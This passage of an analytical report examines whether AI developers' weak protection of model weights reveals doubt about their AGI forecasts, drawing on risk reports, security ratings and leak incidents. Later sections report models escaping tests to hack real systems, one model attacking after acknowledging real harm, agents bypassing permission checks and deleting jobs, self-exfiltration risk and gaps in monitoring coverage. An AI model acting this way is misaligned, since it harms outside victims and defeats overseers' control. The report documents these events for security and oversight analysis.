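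Foreign researchers have particular reason to fear a harsher approach. After the jury's verdict, the Justice Department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that Ding had stolen secrets "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China". Seven months later, the judge found that the evidence did not establish this intent. Although Ding did steal secrets and the government may win its appeal, the case shows how easily officials can treat a Chinese employee's theft as the work of the Chinese state. Companies can reduce the risk of unfair suspicion by vetting people according to what they can access, regardless of nationality.

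Critics from international relations add that a country's defensive measures can look aggressive to its rivals, who then respond in kind. They also doubt that better technology guarantees victory. The United States had far better technology than the Taliban and spent $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan, but withdrew in 2021. Most wars have limited aims, and a country will sacrifice only so much to win them. This is a good reason to doubt that a small lead in AI would let one country dominate the world. The argument is weaker for a model that could help disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, because losing might then threaten the rival's survival.

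### What China is trying to do

People who describe a race to AGI may also be wrong about China's aims. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing toward AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its leaders had not made it a national priority. The government mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI, as part of moving the economy away from cheap exports. They saw no sign of a Chinese programme comparable to the Manhattan Project.

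They thought the real race was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. They also saw a chance for cooperation. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a plan for governing AI that called for ensuring its "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness".

China's leaders may have changed their minds since, as AI has advanced quickly and Chinese companies have come closer to the frontier. Public statements are an uncertain guide in any case. In October 2026, while protesting against the sanctions over Ding, China's commerce ministry credited the country's progress to long-term research, investment and "independent scientific and technological innovation", and denied that stealing trade secrets had played any part, according to ABC News. The ministry had reason to say this whether or not it was true, and the statement does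 not show whether China wants AGI.

China could also want American model weights without wanting AGI. A government that cares most about economic growth could use a better model in its factories and offices, and its intelligence services could use one for hacking. The case for cooperation is therefore compatible with the case for security. The United States could negotiate with China about the dangers of advanced AI while American companies made their models harder to steal, much as rival powers have negotiated over nuclear arms while guarding their own weapons designs.

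States other than China might also steal a model. Anthropic describes a hacking group that used Claude against Ukrainian and European targets, and it linked the group to Russian state espionage. The group stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It wanted the technology for its military value. A government with the same motive would want the weights of a model that could design a better drone, whatever it believed about AGI.

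## What a company's conduct can show about its beliefs

People act on what they want and what they are able to do, as well as on what they believe. Someone who goes out without an umbrella may expect sunshine, not own an umbrella, or not mind getting wet. Some critics take the companies' weak defences as a sign that they don't expect AGI, but those defences could also reflect what the companies want or are able to do.

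### What weak security reveals

Weak security is evidence of disbelief only if it is more common among companies that don't believe their AGI forecasts than among companies that do. As an invented example, suppose that 100 companies believe their forecasts and 100 don't, and that 80 of the believers and 95 of the non-believers have security too weak to stop a leading state. Of the 175 companies with weak security, 80 are believers, so learning that a company's security is weak lowers the probability that it believes its forecasts from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent.

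The probability would fall to 20 per cent only if no more than about 24 of the 100 believers had weak security. So anyone who treats weak security as proof of insincerity is assuming that most sincere companies would already have found a way to stop a leading state. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet stop such a state's top-priority operations. Ladish wrote in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that, according to RAND, some of the necessary research might take five years. If the defences don't exist yet, all 200 companies have weak security, and observing it doesn't change the probability that a company is a believer.

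The same immature technology and the same race hold back both OpenAI and Anthropic, so low ratings for both are only slightly stronger evidence than a low rating for one.

Strong security would be more revealing. In the example, 20 believers and five non-believers can stop an attack by a leading state, so a company with that ability has an 80 per cent chance of being a believer. Good protection against criminals would show much less, because any company protects an expensive product from criminals.

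### When an expensive action is good evidence

The political science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the problem that people can't credibly reveal what they privately know if others know they would gain by lying. An AI executive who is raising money has this problem. One way to address it is a costly signal, an action that requires such a large sacrifice that someone who didn't hold the belief would be unlikely to take it.

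CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements and actions that would harm the sender if it failed to follow through. It describes four kinds, and although its examples mostly concern testing and monitoring AI, each could also apply to security. A company could publicly promise to reach SL4 by a certain date, or spend money it couldn't recover on an isolated data centre. It could also commit to a continuing expense, such as yearly inspections by outsiders, or pay up front for something that might later earn the money back, such as research on secure chips.

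A company's action is evidence that it believes AGI is near only if the action is more worthwhile for a company that believes this than for one that doesn't. Expense alone isn't enough. Anthropic's contracts for computing power are enormous, but a company that expected only strong demand for office software might sign them too. Guarding a research model like a weapon, even though the company will never sell it, is stronger evidence because that makes little sense unless the model is strategically important.

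*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) also considers how easily a signal can be faked. Claims about security are easy to fake because outsiders can't inspect the defences. Even a company with excellent security has good reason not to publish the details, because they would help attackers. A signal's meaning can also change. Withholding a model was once clearly a sacrifice, but it became less informative once it also worked as advertising.

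### Why a sincere company might not pay

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company sincerely expects to build a model that states will want to steal. A security programme would cost $3 billion and reduce the chance of theft by 30 percentage points. Theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $500 billion.

The programme saves the company $1.5 billion on average (30 per cent of $5 billion), half of what it costs. A company that considers only its own losses will decline the programme, even though it would save everyone else $150 billion on average. The company's weak security would then reflect indifference to other people rather than disbelief in AGI.

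The company's decision changes if it cares even slightly about outsiders. If it counts each dollar they lose as one cent of its own, their $150 billion adds another $1.5 billion to the benefit, and the programme breaks even. In general, the company breaks even when

r × (F + w × S) = C

where r is the reduction in the chance of theft, F the company's loss, S everyone else's loss, w the weight it gives to that loss, and C the cost of the programme.

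| Change to the example | Weight at which the company breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The programme costs $8 billion | 4.3% |
| The company has only a one-in-four chance of building such a model | 7% |
| A thief who failed would get a similar model from a rival nine times out of ten | 10% |
| The programme also delays the company by three months, at $5 billion a month | 11% |

The $8 billion figure is a rough estimate based on Ladish's guess that SL5 would take a third of an AI company's budget. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At that rate, a third of this spending would be about $8 billion a year. The estimate leaves out Anthropic's other costs.

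Cost alone is therefore a poor excuse for a company with a public mission. Anthropic tells investors that it must also consider the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct". The law doesn't set a percentage, but one per cent would be very low. Anthropic could also afford the programme, since $3 billion is about 2 per cent of the cash it had in October.

A company has a much stronger excuse for declining the security programme if security causes delay and rivals are easy to steal from. If both are true, it would have to give strangers' interests 110 per cent of the weight it gives its own before the programme was worthwhile. Even a company that weighed them equally would decline, because the programme would cost more than it saved everyone combined.

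Delay could also cause harm. If it let a careless rival build the decisive model first, and that raised the probability of some other $500 billion disaster by 30 percentage points, the added expected harm would cancel the delay's whole benefit to outsiders.

### How long the delay might be

Developers say much the same about slowing down for safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer would prefer that both slow down, but does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. Two sincere developers could therefore both have weak security while wishing it were stronger.

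The strength of this excuse depends on how much security would slow a company down, and the public evidence on that is mostly guesswork. Ladish expected a company that paid for SL5 to fall behind but didn't say by how many months. The defences might take the five years he mentioned to develop, but AI research wouldn't have to stop in the meantime, because security engineers can work while researchers train models. Aschenbrenner imagined developers working at 90 per cent of their normal speed. At that rate, a year's work would take a little over 13 months.

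The nearest thing to an experiment is Anthropic's temporary transfer of product engineers in the spring of 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the quality of Anthropic's models slipped relative to its rivals' in the third quarter. Its revenue still grew 45 per cent in three months. He attributes the slip to unpopular models and strong competition, and the transfer may not have contributed. But the growth suggests that a leading company can survive being slightly behind for a few months. It is weaker evidence about permanent restrictions on who can use which systems.

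It also matters which rival a company fears. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that racing to stay ahead of China makes no sense while China can steal the result. This argument works well against a company that cites China as its reason to hurry, but less well against one that fears another American developer, because that developer would gain from the company's delay without stealing anything.

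### Why Amodei doesn't buy more computing power

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar puzzle about computing power when he asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more of it. Amodei had just said there was roughly an even chance of having a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and at least a 95 per cent chance within ten. Patel thought anyone who expected that should want the largest data centre possible, since such a system could earn trillions of dollars.

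Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly it would bring in money. Once the AI geniuses arrived, he said, trillions in revenue might take one year, two years or even five, though he doubted it would take five. A company has to order data centres a year or two in advance, before it knows how long the revenue will take.

Amodei used simplified figures to explain the danger of buying too much computing. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing a year from then on. But if it placed that order and revenue reached only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. With fivefold growth, revenue would be only $250 billion. Amodei therefore bought enough computing for strong growth, but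 not enough for the growth he thought possible.

Patel objected that real geniuses could start their own companies if existing businesses were slow to employ them, or could work on improving AI. He thought Amodei's caution would suit someone who expected AI to take ten years to generate trillions of dollars. Amodei said that wasn't his view, and that he found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions before 2030. He added that the industry as a whole was building about as much computing capacity as his forecast implied, even if no single company was.

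Amodei was right to be uncertain about demand, though he had guessed too low. In May he said Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, which means it roughly tripled in three months. He said the company was short of computing power as a result (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic has since committed to much more. By 10 November its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion and stretched to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due by the end of 2030, at a little over $100 billion a year. This is a huge bet, but the yearly amount is only about a tenth of what Amodei had called ruinous.

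Amodei's explanation is coherent, and it means that purchases of computing power are better evidence of what a company expects to earn than of when it expects AGI. Most of it doesn't apply to security, however. A thief can use a model before it has earned anything, so the danger of theft depends on the technical forecast, about which Amodei was confident. The consequences of a mistake also differ. Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought too many data centres, but if it spent $3 billion on security two years too early, it would lose at most that amount, whereas if it started two years too late, it could permanently lose control of its model weights.

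One part of his explanation does apply here. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September, or about $5.9 billion a month, roughly what it was earning in the third quarter. If tighter security delayed a new model and customers left, Anthropic might struggle to pay these bills. It could sincerely fear delay for that reason, but it created much of the pressure itself by signing the contracts.

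### Leaders, staff and the organisation

An executive and many of the staff may disagree about a forecast. Staff are useful witnesses because they see unreleased models and are less involved than executives in selling models, although many own shares in the company.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that staff at OpenAI, where he had also worked, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

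If Marks is right, the alarm isn't just a story that leaders tell junior staff without believing it themselves. But senior people may be more concerned because they know more, or because companies founded on this fear promote people who share it. Marks was also talking about the danger of extinction, not about when AGI will arrive.

In July 2026, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made on 28 July, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

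Signers gave up little, since the statement contained no request for any company to slow down yet. Still, 267 people signed anonymously, so they are unlikely to have done it for show. The list shows that the concern extends well beyond a few executives, but not what proportion of staff share it, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy or feared for their jobs.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier developers and four had previously worked at one. Most of the seven saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as AI's inability to come up with truly original ideas.

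All the interviewees were anonymous, so those at the companies had little reason to repeat a sales pitch. Their answers suggest that the belief is common among technical staff, but it may be common because people who hold it apply for these jobs. The sample is also small and probably unrepresentative. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers found ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations. The study doesn't tally when the interviewees expected AGI.

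METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed people about AI's effect on their own work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The forecast rise is proportionally smaller than the previous year's, so they were not expecting a sudden acceleration. METR suspects that even these figures are too high. Its own staff, who know that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, gave the lowest estimates.

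People within a company can also disagree. OpenAI's recent progress had set off a debate among its staff about how far and how fast to go, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Even when leaders and staff agree, the company may not act on their belief, because it also has to satisfy investors and customers. One start-up founder told Field and colleagues that many researchers worry mainly about superintelligence, while their companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amodei has admitted Anthropic struggles to balance its mission with commercial pressure. Weak security may therefore be better evidence of who wins budget disputes than of what people at the company expect from AI.

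### Observations that would separate the two

The companies already run their research much as their forecasts would suggest. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its systems, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday, up from 3.1 in mid-August. Any software company with tools this good might do the same, so these figures are weak evidence that either company believes AGI is near. But they do make it hard for either company to claim later that it didn't know its models were worth stealing.

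Better tests would look for conduct that makes sense mainly for a believer, or that removes one of the excuses for weak security.

| What to check | What would suggest sincerity | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Board papers and long-term budgets | They assume the same dates as the public forecasts | Executives may have talked themselves into a profitable belief |
| Security deadlines | They move forward when the forecast does | The company may set deadlines that it can't meet |
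| Research models that are not for sale | They get more protection than their commercial value justifies | Outsiders can rarely see this protection |
| Precautions that barely slow research | The company has already taken them | Any company with trade secrets might take them |
| Security rules that would bind every developer | The company supports them in private lobbying, even if they would cost it money | It may expect the rules to hurt its rivals more |
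| Security promises | They name a level, a date and an inspector who is free to publish a failure | The inspector may be less capable than a state |

Ladish's reason for the last caution is that companies normally test their defences by hiring people to break in, but state hackers are better than the best of these testers. State hackers can also do things testers can't legally do, such as planting spies among the staff.

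Board papers and budgets would be the most direct evidence, because companies write them to guide decisions, not to impress the public. Outsiders seldom see them unless a court or regulator demands them. Deadlines are easier to check. Anthropic's July 2027 deadline for hardening its systems already falls some months after its early-2027 forecast. A company that believed its forecast could still have such a late deadline because it started late or because the work takes so long. But if Anthropic moved its forecast earlier again without moving the deadline, it would be harder to believe that the forecast guides its security planning.

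## How well model weights are protected today

In the most recent public estimate, published by the *Financial Times* on 4 December 2026, two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's security scale. If they are right, either company could probably keep out a criminal gang, but neither could count on stopping a leading state's routine operations.

The two people are anonymous, and Reuters could not verify the article, according to The Jerusalem Post. According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, but Anthropic did not offer a higher rating of its own. The objection is reasonable, because outsiders can interview former staff and study what a company publishes, but they can't easily find out whether a control works or how many employees are exempt from it. Better information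 could raise or lower the rating, since a company may have defences it keeps quiet about or gaps it hasn't noticed.

Others have reached similar conclusions. Rosen, the former White House official, agrees on the record, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. In June 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, found that protection against espionage was poor after meeting insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers. The Washington Times (2024) described the security measures at some of them as "pitiful". These judgements may not be independent, since few people know enough to judge.

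On the day the *Financial Times* article appeared, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called on developers to let independent evaluators into their internal systems to assess models' capabilities and safety measures. Anthropic could remove its own objection by letting such evaluators examine its weight security and publish a rating.

### What Anthropic says it cannot stop

A company's admission of weakness is better evidence than an anonymous rating, because the company knows its own systems and has little reason to understate their strength. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) includes an appendix on weight security, which a security blogger summarises in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The protections aim to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and hacktivists, who break into computers for a political cause. Anthropic says they do not cover sophisticated insiders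 or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack.

The table compares that scope with RAND's scale. It uses Anthropic's 2025 definition of a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

| Attacker | RAND level that should stop it | Do Anthropic's protections aim to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups and corporate spies | SL3 | Yes |
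| Insiders with no route to the systems that process weights | SL3 | Yes, unless a state has recruited or compromised them |
| Insiders who have access to those systems or could request it | SL3 | No |
| States using previously unknown flaws | SL4 or SL5 | No |

Anthropic's published account alone supports a rating of "just below SL3", at least for insiders. The company may still be able to stop some of the insiders it doesn't promise to stop. For example, a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights would hinder a dishonest researcher even if Anthropic's promise doesn't cover that researcher.

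Anthropic also says that the attackers it leaves out could defeat any frontier developer's defences. This is plausible, but Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' defences any better than RAND can inspect Anthropic's. The claim also makes Anthropic's own weakness look normal.

Models get different levels of protection. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was then the most capable of its models under the lighter ASL-2 rules. Lighter protection is sensible if the older models are no longer worth much to a thief. The newest models are the valuable targets, including Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff can use.

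A thief might be able to get a restricted model's abilities by stealing a public one. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public and allows only invited organisations to use Claude Mythos 5, but both have the same weights, according to the blogger's summary. Fable 5 is safer to sell because separate programs block more dangerous requests. Those programs wouldn't come with a stolen copy of the weights, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5's abilities.

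### The controls Anthropic lists

Anthropic names ten controls on access to its weights. The table describes them in general terms.

| Control | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave the network | Copying a very large file quickly |
| Approval by two people for access to weights | Theft by one employee, or through one stolen account |
| A list of the only programs that may run | Running a thief's software on company machines |
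| Physical security keys for logging in | Getting in with a stolen password |
| Checks that each device has authorisation | Getting in from a thief's own computer |
| Restrictions on cloud storage locations | Moving files to storage that the thief controls |
| A fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts | Using a stolen login for long |
| Division of the network into separate parts | Moving from one hacked machine to the others |
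| Central monitoring for unusual activity | Working unnoticed |
| Rejection of powerful commands from unapproved locations | Controlling systems from outside |

Several of these protections are at least a year and a half old. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) listed limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and control over which software employees' machines can run. Anthropic said its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect".

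The limit on outgoing data works because weights are so large. Suppose a model's file takes up 2.8 terabytes, about the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter. A thief who can send out 100 megabytes a second could copy the whole file in less than eight hours. At one megabyte a second, it would take 32 days, which gives the company much longer to notice. These speeds are illustrative. The company can't set the limit at zero, because the data centre has to send answers to customers. The limit does nothing to stop someone from carrying out a storage device, and almost nothing to protect a research method that fits in a short message.

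Two-person approval has a similar weakness, since a thief could recruit two people or take over both accounts. The controls are much stronger in combination, because a thief who controls both accounts still has to get the file out, and a slow transfer leaves time for monitoring to detect it.

Anthropic has added caveats to six of the ten controls but hasn't made the caveats public or said which six controls they apply to. It may have had a good reason, because a list of exceptions would help an attacker. But readers can't tell whether the exceptions are small, such as one old system awaiting replacement, or large, such as an exemption for hundreds of researchers. An outsider allowed to see the full text could determine this without publishing the text.

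### How far outsiders can check

The outside review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might act against their makers' intentions, so it doesn't fill this gap. The reviewers, writing for METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced more access for independent evaluators.

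Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's board, has the power to request an external review of the whole report. Mowshowitz points out that it had not done so and thinks it should, at least next time.

Independent checks matter because a company can be wrong about its own controls. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic mistakenly ran its contractors' conversations with Claude without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The conversations involved about 50,000 people and some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse. The mistake did not involve model weights, but it affected a safeguard that Anthropic considered essential.

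Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents also has gaps, and these are more relevant to theft. An agent that writes code and runs jobs on sensitive computers can do much of what an employee can. In one case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and the company's automated monitoring didn't cover them. One of these agents deleted a large number of other people's jobs, apparently by mistake, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared.

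Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the skipped checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or every use of its sensitive computers.

Anthropic monitors all of its internal traffic in one category but only 0.2 per cent in another, which includes the traffic from the security tests in which its models attacked real systems. If it samples each request independently, the chance that at least one is checked is 18 per cent for an operation of 100 requests (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) and about 86 per cent for one of 1,000. A long operation would therefore probably be sampled, but the monitor would still have to flag it as suspicious. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

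It is hard to rank developers by their disclosures, because a company that hid such problems would look more secure than Anthropic does. The December ratings concern OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't establish how secure Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI are. Those companies' 2025 policies help little, since they are mostly promises about future models, and what Google DeepMind and xAI claimed about their security at the time is now more than a year old.

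### Break-ins and leaks

A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. There is no public evidence that the hacker took any model weights, but the break-in could still have been serious because staff discuss research methods in messages.

A company that protects its weights at SL3 can protect its documents much less well. This gap matters more now that AI companies are making discoveries of military value. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unpublished findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A spy might need to steal only a few pages of mathematics to obtain those findings.

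In March 2026, unpublished Anthropic files became public and revealed that the company had built Claude Mythos. According to a chronology by the anonymous writer bra-khet, Anthropic described the files as "early drafts of content considered for publication", and the resulting fall in share prices erased about $14.5 billion in a single session, with a fund of cybersecurity companies down by as much as 6.1 per cent. Rivals learned from the files that a powerful model existed, but the files did not include the model itself.

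A month later, people used Mythos Preview itself without permission. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that an unauthorised group got in through access Anthropic had given to an outside contractor, on the day the company launched the model for selected partners. Anthropic instead says that contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key worked for Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks.

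The two accounts probably describe the same incident. Both involve an outside contractor, and the dates fit if the group first got in on launch day and Anthropic discovered it two weeks later. The accounts differ on whether the contractors were the intruders or other people got in through them, and the public evidence doesn't settle this.

According to the blogger's summary of Anthropic's report, nobody took weights or customer data. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which would have been impossible if someone had copied the weights. But the delay before Anthropic found out is worrying. Anthropic generally counts a distillation attempt as successful only if it involves at least about 10,000 exchanges and makes the copy measurably better. Someone could reach that number in two weeks with only about 700 exchanges a day. There is no sign that the group tried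 this, and Anthropic has said it saw no distillation attempts against Mythos.

In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI's systems with help from Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, as Rao (2026) explains in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Such programmes reward researchers for reporting flaws so that the company can fix them.

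A company that invites this kind of test deserves some credit, and getting into one of its systems is far short of copying its weights. But the case raises doubts about what an SL3 rating means now. In 2024, RAND envisioned the SL3 attacker as a team of ten experienced professionals working for several months. If AI tools let three people do the work of ten, or ten do the work of a hundred, a company can become less safe even if it keeps all its old defences.

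States have these tools too. The *New York Times* reported that the suspected Chinese hackers who breached networks used by the CIA and FBI had an AI-powered program called Artex, which can automate attacks and move quickly from one organisation to the next. Reuters could not verify the story.

### Models that attacked outside systems

In the summer of 2026, some of the attackers were the companies' own models. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) lists this among the breaches that preceded the industry's August open letter on cyber defence.

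On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. To measure the models' hacking ability, Anthropic had turned off their safeguards against it. The models should not have been able to reach the internet, but another company had set up the test environment incorrectly.

Anthropic found these cases only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's trouble. Mowshowitz counts 141,006 times that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during such testing. He asks how confident Anthropic can be that it would notice a dangerous model, given that it missed this.

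The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case on 4 August. It had deliberately given models internet access, again without their usual safeguards. Between 25 and 28 July it ran one hacking exercise 122 times, and in ten runs a model took unauthorised action against real targets. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

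Anthropic later analysed an incident in which Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers altered the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm. Anthropic says in its defence that the models only tried to solve the exercises.

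The victims of these incidents were outside organisations, and no developer's weights were stolen. But the incidents show failures at two basic tasks of weight security, controlling what a system can connect to and noticing when it does something unusual. The British test is weaker evidence of a failure to control connections, since the institute had opened the connection itself. The failure in Anthropic's three cases was in a contractor's test environment, which may have had far looser protection than the computers that hold Anthropic's most valuable weights.

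A model could also copy its own weights out of the company. Anthropic includes this "self-exfiltration" among the dangers it assesses, and argues that it would probably catch a model that tried. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from doing this, and thinks an escape by Model 2 would be quite bad.

### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

No one has publicly confirmed that a frontier model's weights were taken in any of these incidents. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies tried to replicate Claude's capabilities, but this concerns distillation, not theft of the weights. The leaks that RAND counted in 2024 show that weights can get out, but they involved earlier models and are not evidence of a state breaking into OpenAI or Anthropic today.

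The lack of a confirmed theft is less reassuring than it sounds, because a theft might never become public. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has already stolen a leading model. Hearing of no theft should lower that estimate to about 4 per cent if the public would have a 90 per cent chance of learning of one, but only to about 26 per cent if that chance were 20 per cent.

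The lower figure for disclosure is easier to believe, because a state that stole a model would have good reason to use it secretly, and the victim might not know. Anthropic took about two weeks to discover that outsiders were using its most closely held model, and they were apparently contractors with a stolen key rather than professional spies.

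## What protection against a state would take, and how long

At SL3 on RAND's scale, a company protects its model weights mainly with software. Intelligence agencies are better than criminals at getting past software defenses, partly because they collect zero-days, which are flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about. The higher levels therefore rely more on hardware limits and isolated networks.

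| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights sit | A few central servers that hold only sensitive data | A physically separate system with a few defined connections | An isolated network, or special tamper-proof devices that did not exist in 2024 |
| Limit on outgoing data | Software makes the weights hard to copy | Hardware holds outgoing traffic to about 5% of the file's size a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month leaves the isolated network by any route |
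| Physical access | At least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints | Guards at all times, and no phones or laptops nearby | Armed guards, and nobody works alone |
| Security team | Two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people, at least ten with experience of state hackers | Also a dedicated team that searches for zero-days |
| Independent layers of protection | Two | Four | Eight |

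RAND counts a layer as independent only if it would hold after every other layer had failed. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through each independent layer. The attacker would get through two layers 9 per cent of the time, four layers less than 1 per cent, and eight layers less than once in 10,000 attempts. But if several layers rely on the same chip or the same administrator, one weakness could defeat them all.

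Even SL3 is inconvenient for researchers. Under RAND's benchmark, no more than 100 people may run their own code on the weights, and only if the output is limited. No more than 50 may work with the weights freely, on an isolated network. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work break these rules because they give the user full access to the weights.

SL4 is much more disruptive. RAND expects popular machine-learning software to fail an SL4 review because it depends on so many other programs, so a company would have to secure it with great effort or write its own. Any change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait about a day, so that several people have time to notice a malicious one. The security team can also veto product decisions, even for commercially important products.

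### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public design for SL5. The draft is dated March and was published in May. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, wrote it after consulting about 100 specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. Contributors include the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

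The draft adapts US rules for protecting government secrets, including the building standards for rooms where officials handle intelligence. It focuses on measures that a company must plan years ahead, so it is not a complete list.

Thiergart and colleagues designed their network for a company close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the network has no outside connections and the company could not use it to serve the public.

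| Control | Attack it makes harder | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Breaking in over the internet | They can use the network only from protected sites |
| "Weight enclaves", inner zones that run only approved code | Running a program that copies the weights | They can't write and test code interactively inside the enclave |
| Shielded, windowless rooms with guarded entrances | Walking in, listening through walls or picking up radio signals from equipment | They can't bring in phones or hold video calls |
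| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Planting, bribing or blackmailing an employee | They must disclose their background and, in more sensitive jobs, their foreign contacts and travel |
| Approval by two people | Theft by one employee, or through one stolen account | They must wait for a colleague before any sensitive operation |
| Verified chips and software | Hiding a back door in a component, or reading weights from a server's memory | They have fewer tools to choose from and wait longer for new ones |
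| Screening of incoming data | Poisoning training data, or planting text that manipulates a model | They must wait before using new data |

The enclaves could make the largest training runs much harder. Each must fit within a single facility, and the company can't connect one directly to another. Staff must carry large data transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Training one model across several distant data centres requires the sites to exchange updates frequently. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could instead synchronise once a day by physical delivery, but they say such training may be infeasible.

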